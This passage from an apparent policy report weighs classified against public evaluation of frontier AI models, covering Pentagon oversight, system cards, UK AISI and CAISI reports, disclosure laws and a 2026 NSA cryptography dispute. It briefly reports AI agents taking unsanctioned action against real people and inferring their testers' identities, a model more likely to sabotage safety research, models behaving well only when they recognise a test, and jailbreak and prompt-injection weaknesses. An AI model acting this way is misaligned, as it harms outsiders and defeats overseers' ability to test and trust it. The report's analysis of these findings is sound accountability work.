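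The office also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. Staff cuts may not have been the only reason, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) refers to several factors behind the shorter list. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office would need more of the secure workspace that testers must have to read classified test results.

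GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, is more useful for AI in particular than this evidence about weapons testing in general. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was in charge of overseeing responsible AI across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO had filled three of the ten positions authorised for that work. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

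Three people could not closely check 378 uses, so the CDAO must have relied heavily on what other parts of the department told it. These figures don't show that any particular model was badly tested, because the military services and intelligence agencies have their own testers, and an unfinished task may be a training course or a policy document.

Much of the remaining evidence will probably never be published:

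- a model's scores on classified tasks, and the tasks themselves;
- the weaknesses that security assessors found in a classified installation, and the conditions attached to its authorization;
- the results of senior reviews of particular weapons, on which the Pentagon told reporters it "cannot comment", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023);
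- the contract waivers under NSPM-11, which agency heads report to two presidential assistants.

Even unclassified records can be hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue for. An agency that rejects a model for its own use has no general duty to tell the public, even if the same model is sold commercially.

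### The agency as user and judge

Reviewers of a commercial release mostly want to know what harm strangers could do with the model. An agency testing a model for its own use also has to find out whether it does the job well. The two can therefore judge the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a model refuses to write code that breaks into a network, a commercial tester would record a working safeguard, but a military hacking unit would record a fault. The agency may ask for a version that refuses less, and the public system card would then describe a noticeably different model from the one on the classified network.

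The agency also wants the model to pass. The CDAO describes its mission as "accelerating" the adoption of AI and includes "beating bureaucracy" in it, but it also oversees whether the department uses AI responsibly. The office now reports to the department's under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for the developmental testing office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* examines this change. An official who delays a model will have to explain the delay to superiors who have promised speed. The harm from approving a bad model may not appear for years, and no one may ever trace it to the model.

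Defenders of this arrangement can reply that users have the best reason to test a model hard, because a unit that relies on an unreliable one may lose soldiers, while the company that sold it may lose a customer. The agency also knows the job, has the real data, and can watch how its staff use the model after approval. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, people who want the capability and people who worry about its safety want the same tests.

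This argument works well for failures that users notice and can report to someone with the power to act. The military's history shows that users often can't reach such a person. POGO traces the creation of DOT&E to weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had deadly malfunctions in combat, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun. The soldiers who depended on the rifle had good reason to want it tested, but they did not decide when it was ready. DOT&E is a partial remedy because it reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary and does not run the programmes it judges. It now plans to reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. That could reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix, but it would also make the office more dependent on data from people who want the product to succeed.

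The argument is weaker still when a model's errors harm people outside the agency. A model that misses a threat harms the agency's own mission, and staff will probably investigate. If a model wrongly marks a civilian as a target or an innocent person for surveillance, the agency may never discover the mistake. Testers can look for such errors only if they have instructions to do so, such as the 2024 rule on civilian casualty estimates.

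## What is evaluated and reported in public

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Government institutes and independent evaluators also publish findings, usually on models that the developer has let them test. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some of this information, which they previously published by choice.

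### Safety policies and system cards

A developer's safety policy, written in advance, names the abilities the developer considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes what the developer will do when a model reaches that threshold. Readers can compare the policy with the test results in the system card.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine include conditions for halting a release. Only seven describe how testers will try to draw out a model's full abilities. Without that effort, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

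Most of the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, so two careful people could disagree about the same results. Samadi (2026) notes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI reaches such decisions by weighing all the evidence, and that Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This probably reflects the state of the science, but it also means that outsiders can't check a company's decision by applying its policy themselves.

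### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic published its card for these two models when they launched on June 9, 2026. The card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose writer skipped parts of the card.

The short section on training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but does not give the model's size, its architecture or the computing power used to train it. Anthropic describes the new safeguards more fully. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are programs that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and building rival models. When a classifier detects such a request in the Claude app, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

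Because the model has two configurations, Anthropic can report results with and without these safeguards, and it states which version it used in each test. On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work to that model. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By June 12 the government knew of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around them.

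The biology and chemistry tests show how much judgement goes into a published conclusion. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class experts whom a team would need for a new one. The evidence included:

- a chemistry trial in which seven people with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet;
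- a trial in which five teams of three worked on catastrophic biological scenarios;
- an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus.

The crop exercise, a harmless stand-in for weapons work, gave the strongest sign that the model might be near CB-2. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The trials had so few participants that repeating them could give a noticeably different result. Most of the human trials used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly.

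The company also published some unflattering conclusions. It wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. That statement is more informative about the risk of theft than most of the scores.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. UK AISI tested the model's hacking abilities, cyber safeguards and behaviour, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research. No section heading mentions CAISI or the NSA, although Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but its introduction to their work gives no example of a launch that changed as a result. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final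 decision on how a model's abilities affect its risk analysis.

When a company revises a public card, there is a public record of the change. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed how the classifier for AI development worked and recorded this in the card's changelog. On June 25 it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions) from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card.

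### UK AISI and independent evaluators

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across those tests. According to the regulatory news service MLex, the institute reported that every model it tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, although finding one took its testers 40 times longer than before. This information is more useful to a legislator tracking how the technology is changing than to a hospital choosing between two products.

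UK AISI also publishes reports on individual models, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, and Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026. Other results appear in the developer's card, as with Mythos 5, so readers may have to look in both places for the institute's findings. Like CAISI, the institute needs developers' goodwill to test unreleased models, though that doesn't show that it has softened any particular report.

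UK AISI has been fairly open about its own mistakes. It reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) worked out which organisation was running the test and inferred the identity of a human operator. In 2026 the institute also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Because these reports are public, other testers can use them to fix their own sandboxes.

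Independent evaluators have even less leverage. METR can publish research under its own name, but it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before launch or without safeguards. In the Mythos 5 card, METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers. This agreement is some evidence for the conclusion because METR is a separate organisation, but Anthropic decided what access METR had.

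### What CAISI has published

CAISI and its predecessor appear to have published eight reports on particular models or model families. The two from 2024, both joint work with UK AISI, cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other six cover models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. At most five of the eight published reports were out by then, so the public had seen roughly less than an eighth of the evaluations. The fraction is imprecise because one report can cover several models and NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. A report may also be missing from the eight, since NIST's own list of the centre's posts leaves out the one on Kimi K2 Thinking.

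The reports are quite informative. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, for example, describes the benchmarks, the test set-up and the statistics. One chart puts American and Chinese models on a common scale, where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

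CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. ExploitBench, which also appears in Anthropic's card, measures whether a model can build a complete attack on a software flaw it has been shown. Evidently a government can publish a model's hacking score, the name of the test and the stages the model reached.

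These reports also contain results for American models, but mostly for comparison. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the main finding of the April 2026 evaluation. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it made clear that "American AI dominates". In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition between the United States and China among CAISI's main areas of work. The Office of Senator Budd praised CAISI for making such comparisons "in a public fashion".

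CAISI can test open-weight models without permission, which probably explains much of this. But American companies and their customers can't learn from the reports what the government found in a domestic rival's unreleased model. The 2024 reports show that the government can publish such findings when the developer agrees.

CAISI still publishes guidance on testing methods, although it has halted other publication and says very little about what its own tests have found in American models. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new term for AI.)

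### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law centers on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But the state's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its published framework.

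New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, normally face extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to METR, the code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

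| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and outside testing | Much the same | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to address systemic risk |
| Filed confidentially | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework and model report; serious incidents |
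| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Largely as in California | In published summaries, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
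| Power to restrict a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Military uses | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk | Largely as in California | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

A Californian developer that redacts part of a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to an August 2026 risk report that Anthropic labels as redacted.

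For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. California's fine would matter little to such a company, which might care more about a public lawsuit over a false safety statement.

The European regulator, the Commission's AI Office, also sees much more than the public does. Under the code, a developer gives the office its model report by the time of launch, and may redact that copy only where national security law requires it. An American developer could presumably use this exception to leave out a classified score from the NSA, in which case the AI Office would judge the model without the American government's finding.

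All three laws leave gaps around military use and cancelled releases. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The European exemption covers only systems with exclusively military or security purposes, so the Act should still cover a model sold to both the public and an army. California requires developers to publish a report only once they deploy a model. A company that shelves a model after a frightening test may have to tell the state about risks from using it internally, but it does not have to tell the public why it didn't release the model.

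### Whether outsiders can check the results

The main weakness of public evaluation is that developers normally choose the tests, the version of the model and the wording of the summary, and outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. The disclosure laws require summaries of some results, but do not prescribe a common set of tests that would let readers compare companies.

In 2025 most companies reported tests of their models either with safeguards or without them, but not both. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried to assess both conditions for four models that are no longer current. They lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the mild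 questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. These outside researchers found an important difference between the two products without special access, but they could only guess what the models would have done without safeguards.

The wording of a card can mislead even when its numbers are right. Samadi examines OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasive ability as "Medium". The text results had only marginally crossed the threshold from low risk, and the voice results had not crossed it, so the label made the model look slightly more dangerous than much of the evidence did.

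*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on settings that customers cannot use, and others would have cost too much to repeat. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores, though it still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

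The researchers' sharpest criticism concerns a result from UK AISI, whose tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its card, but placed it beneath a headline that Simula considers reassuring. This is mixed evidence about public reporting. Anthropic did publish an embarrassing government result, and outsiders noticed it and could dispute the emphasis, which they could not do with a classified finding.

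Simula also says that Mythos 5 had become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In its summary, Anthropic describes the model as broadly level with its predecessors and reports the best result yet on one outside benchmark. Both could be right, because the card contains several prompt injection tests. Settling the question would require rerunning those tests on the same model. Nobody outside Anthropic could do that when Simula published its analysis, because the export control directive had led the company to shut off both models for every customer.

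## The case for classified evaluation

Thoroughly testing a dangerous ability tends to produce dangerous material. When a model breaks into a well-defended network, for example, the transcript shows others how to do it. Public reports avoid this by omitting such details or by covering milder tests, such as Anthropic's crop-defence exercise. Defenders of classified evaluation object that the most serious dangers are then tested least rigorously. They want people with security clearances to test the dangerous ability itself and tell everyone else only what to do about the result.

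Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, took a similar position in a post on December 2, 2026, after a briefing on newly found weaknesses in encryption. He urged everyone to replace the affected encryption but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (reproduced in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

### What a result can teach an attacker

The classic example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. Banks used it for decades. The NSA had privately influenced the design. Outside cryptographers worried that the key, at only 56 bits, was so short that a rich enough attacker might try every possible key. They also worried about the S-boxes, eight small tables that the cipher uses to scramble data, because nobody would explain them. Some people suspected that the NSA had hidden a back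 door in them.

Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted results. Some patterns of differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The method worked very well on several other ciphers, but against DES it needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, which no real attacker was likely to get. Biham and Shamir also found that replacing the S-boxes, the cipher's lookup tables, with random tables made DES much weaker.

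Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack and used it on other ciphers.

The tables strongly support the case for secrecy, but the key weakens it. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the tables but also tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all became 256 times easier than with 64 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Outside critics could see the key's length and were right about it, but they were wrong about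 the tables, whose purpose was secret. The secrecy also left people who relied on other ciphers without public warning of the attack for some 16 years.

Most AI test results are much less instructive than the reasons behind the S-boxes. The hacking results that CAISI and UK AISI published for Kimi K3, for example, didn't include an exploit. Once a model is on sale, an attacker can probably learn more from the model than from a report about it. The argument for secrecy is strongest when a model has found a flaw that nobody has fixed.

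### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

Some tests of AI models can't be run without state secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which lawyers call "born secret", unless the government has declassified it. Ordinary classification mostly covers information the government owns or controls, but the government reads the Act as covering a private person's ideas too. The courts have never fully settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb after similar material appeared elsewhere.

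The Act makes every step of a test difficult for a developer. To write good questions, testers have to know which details a bomb-builder would be missing, and those details are secret. They also have to know the correct answers to mark the model's responses. An employee without a clearance who got a correct design detail out of a model might not recognise it, and the company would then have Restricted Data on an ordinary server. Anthropic has said that the secrecy makes such evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone" (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

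Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. By August 2025 they had worked together for more than a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The department already had servers in a section of Amazon's cloud approved for Top Secret work. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, describes how NNSA staff used that cloud to red-team successive Claude models, acting as attackers to try to get dangerous help from them. The public has not seen their questions or Claude's answers.

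The classified work did produce a useful safeguard, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and benign, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. According to FedScoop, Anthropic built it from a list of risk indicators that the NNSA supplied. The list presumably contained nothing classified, since the classifier runs on Claude's ordinary traffic. To protect customers' privacy, the developers tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and it labelled 96% of them correctly. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* adds that it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

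Those figures are good, but they are weaker evidence about everyday use than they seem. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts gives an overall error rate of 4% only if about three quarters of the prompts were harmful (0.77 × 5.2% ≈ 4%). If both figures come from one set of about 300 prompts, only 70 or so were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of those 70. If a million students and engineers asked about reactors, it would wrongly flag 20,000 of them. Anthropic wrote that early data from real conversations suggested the classifier was working well, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

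The government's instructions on testing models for nuclear risks have since become less extensive. NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that Trump rescinded, required the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of whether models add to nuclear and radiological risks. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 has no nuclear counterpart.

Sceptics doubt that the danger justifies the effort. Briefly's summary points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. That shows a determined state doesn't need Claude, but it is less reassuring about a small group with no weapons scientists. Such a group would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. The nuclear case is therefore the clearest one for classified testing and possibly one of the less urgent. It also doesn't apply very well to other fields, because most dangerous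 knowledge of biology and software is in the open literature and no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act stops a developer from testing for it.

### Tests that developers have already seen

Published questions can end up in training data and inflate a model's scores. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this error is at least on the cautious side, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

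The bigger worry is that a developer who wants a low score could train a model to fail or refuse the known questions while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact. The WMDP question set shows how this could happen without bad faith. Its creators published it in 2024 partly so that researchers could practise "unlearning", or removing hazardous knowledge from a model. One of the first methods lowered scores so much that a regulator who looked only at the WMDP score would have thought the model was safe. Jakub Łucki and colleagues then found that retraining such a model on ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous abilities.

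Tests of behaviour are even easier to spoil, because a model trained on descriptions of a scheming test may recognise the test and behave well only while taking it.

Many unclassified testers keep their questions private, but private questions can still leak. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld a separate set. Even a tester who takes no money from a developer usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where staff could log them. A classified facility with its own copy of the model can run the test without sending the questions to the developer, which I think is the best argument for such a facility in this area.

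Evaluators can keep the questions secret and still publish the scores, as an examination board does when it withholds the paper until the exam and releases the grades afterwards. But hiding the questions makes errors harder to catch, because outsiders regularly find wrong answers and ambiguous wording in published benchmarks, and nobody outside a classified programme can check the NSA's.

### What developers say in private

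A company has good reasons to keep an alarming result to itself. Rivals could learn how far along its model is, customers might leave, and someone might quote the result in a lawsuit. If officials can promise secrecy, most of these reasons no longer apply to sharing the result with them.

The events behind Prince's post are the best evidence that this works. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had "promptly" told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations had been going on since the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant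 mathematics. None of this became public for months.

This is only one case, and the companies had other reasons to speak up. Their own systems depend on the same encryption, and they needed the government's help to get everyone else to replace it. They also told CAISI, a civilian body, so the promise of confidentiality may have mattered more than the involvement of an intelligence agency. The European AI Office receives full model reports on similar terms without classifying them. There is also no public sign that the government classified the companies' findings. The companies say they restricted access themselves and consulted officials on what to disclose. The most impressive recent example of secrecy in AI testing may therefore have involved companies withholding their findings without any classification.

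### Acting quickly

Security agencies have staff on duty around the clock, secure lines to other departments, and people who can read fresh intelligence about an attack. They can act on evidence without first preparing a public version of it. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to red-team top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. CAISI could hardly match that capacity on its small budget.

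An older case shows how keeping a flaw secret can give defenders time to prepare. The NSA found a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which let attackers pass off malicious software as genuine, and told Microsoft privately. On January 14, 2020, Microsoft released a repair, the NSA published a warning, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to install the repair within ten business days. Attackers learned of the flaw on the same day the repair became available.

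The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch in June 2026. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones, "like a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name these models, so readers can't tell whether the interventions were quick or right.

Much of this speed comes from staff and legal powers that a civilian agency could also have. Secrecy can also slow things down. The companies had been talking to officials since the summer, but the NSA didn't warn the public until December 2. In the warning, which Tsai reproduces, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If so, every month of silence gave them more to collect. The delay may still have been worthwhile if officials used it to work out what people should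 do, but that is hard to judge because the companies chose not to publish exact discovery dates.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The government may have asked the companies to pause research as well as to keep quiet. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and could not establish whether all the companies complied.

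OpenAI had apparently already slowed down. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, a security blog, 2026) quotes a November 30 report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear whether the NSA's request prompted his instruction.

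In the joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The newly found weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

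Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Its statement doesn't settle what it asked for, because an agency could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI after asking for a pause in one narrow field.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause would keep the companies from producing more results that could be stolen, and a few months' delay would be valuable if defenders used the time to replace vulnerable systems.

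Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, disagrees. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing down discovery. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If Americans stop looking for weaknesses, someone else may find one first and keep it secret.

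The disagreement is largely about whether an adversary is more likely to steal the discovery or make it independently. The joint statement partly supports Goldwasser, since researchers at two companies found weaknesses separately. But they may not have found the same ones, and both companies have computing resources that few others can match.

The NSA's double role makes a small team under its supervision harder to accept. The agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it can use weaknesses that nobody else knows about. It reportedly exploited a Windows flaw known as EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used. Criminals and states then used that tool in the destructive attacks of 2017. Supporters of secrecy can fairly answer that in 2026 the NSA warned the public earlier than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

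The NSA's warning also gave away part of the secret. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published within hours, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared the new advice with the agency's standing recommendations and concluded that the problem probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical structures that many websites and apps use to agree on keys and sign data. The next day the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. (Cryptographers call a system broken when any attack takes less effort than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.) Others thought the inference weak, because the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended list a decade earlier. Still, an attacker reading these posts would have had a good idea of where to look, while ordinary users had only rumours. Caputo, Pantazi and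 Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its findings did not affect any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing was ideal because engineers were still choosing the next generation of standards and could drop a weak candidate before anyone depended on it.

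## The case for public evaluation

Anyone could read and check Anthropic's published attack on HAWK, so it could help engineers the company had never heard of. Supporters of public evaluation want AI tests to work the same way. They believe testers should publish their criteria, methods and results unless they have a specific reason to withhold a detail. Most accept that some details should stay secret, but they object when officials also hide everything else about a test.

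### Who wants publication, and why

Researchers want other people to find their mistakes and reuse their methods. When a test is public, a rival laboratory can spot a badly worded question, rerun the test on a newer model, or discover that a result depended on an unusual setting. Simula complained that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's results by reproducing them. Researchers need a lot of detail for this work, including the set-up, the scoring and some transcripts, but the same material is the most likely to help an attacker.

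Civil-liberties and accountability groups need much less technical detail. They mainly want to know who gets early access to a model, who decides that, and under what rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, complained in August 2026 that the public had "no visibility" into who was shaping the White House framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit to obtain the framework, makes the fullest version of this argument, which is that without the rules, Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review it, and a company left out can't learn why. Some companies or countries might get special access through influence or favouritism. The argument doesn't depend on proof that this has happened, because outsiders can't tell a fair choice of partners from a corrupt one while the list is secret.

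The complaint also notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. An unpublished decision to delay a model could easily affect the value of those shares. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). She added that it also leads to avoidable mistakes, which is close to what the researchers say.

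Market liberals base their case on the rule of law: they want companies to know the rules in advance and to be able to contest decisions. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that even a strict vetting system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons for restricting a model and let industry and scientists criticise the decision and appeal. After the White House declined to publish its framework, the institute warned that a hidden process could become as prescriptive as licensing.

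Some market liberals would prefer no government vetting. An article from the American Enterprise Institute recommends relying instead on companies' reputations, lawsuits after actual harm, and industry standards that grow out of experience. That approach arguably needs public information even more than vetting does, because customers can't sue over a flaw or switch to a competitor if they never hear of it.

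These groups disagree about what officials should publish. Cato sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Protect Democracy told the court that it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Ibrahim objects that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good, and publishing the framework alone might not fix that.

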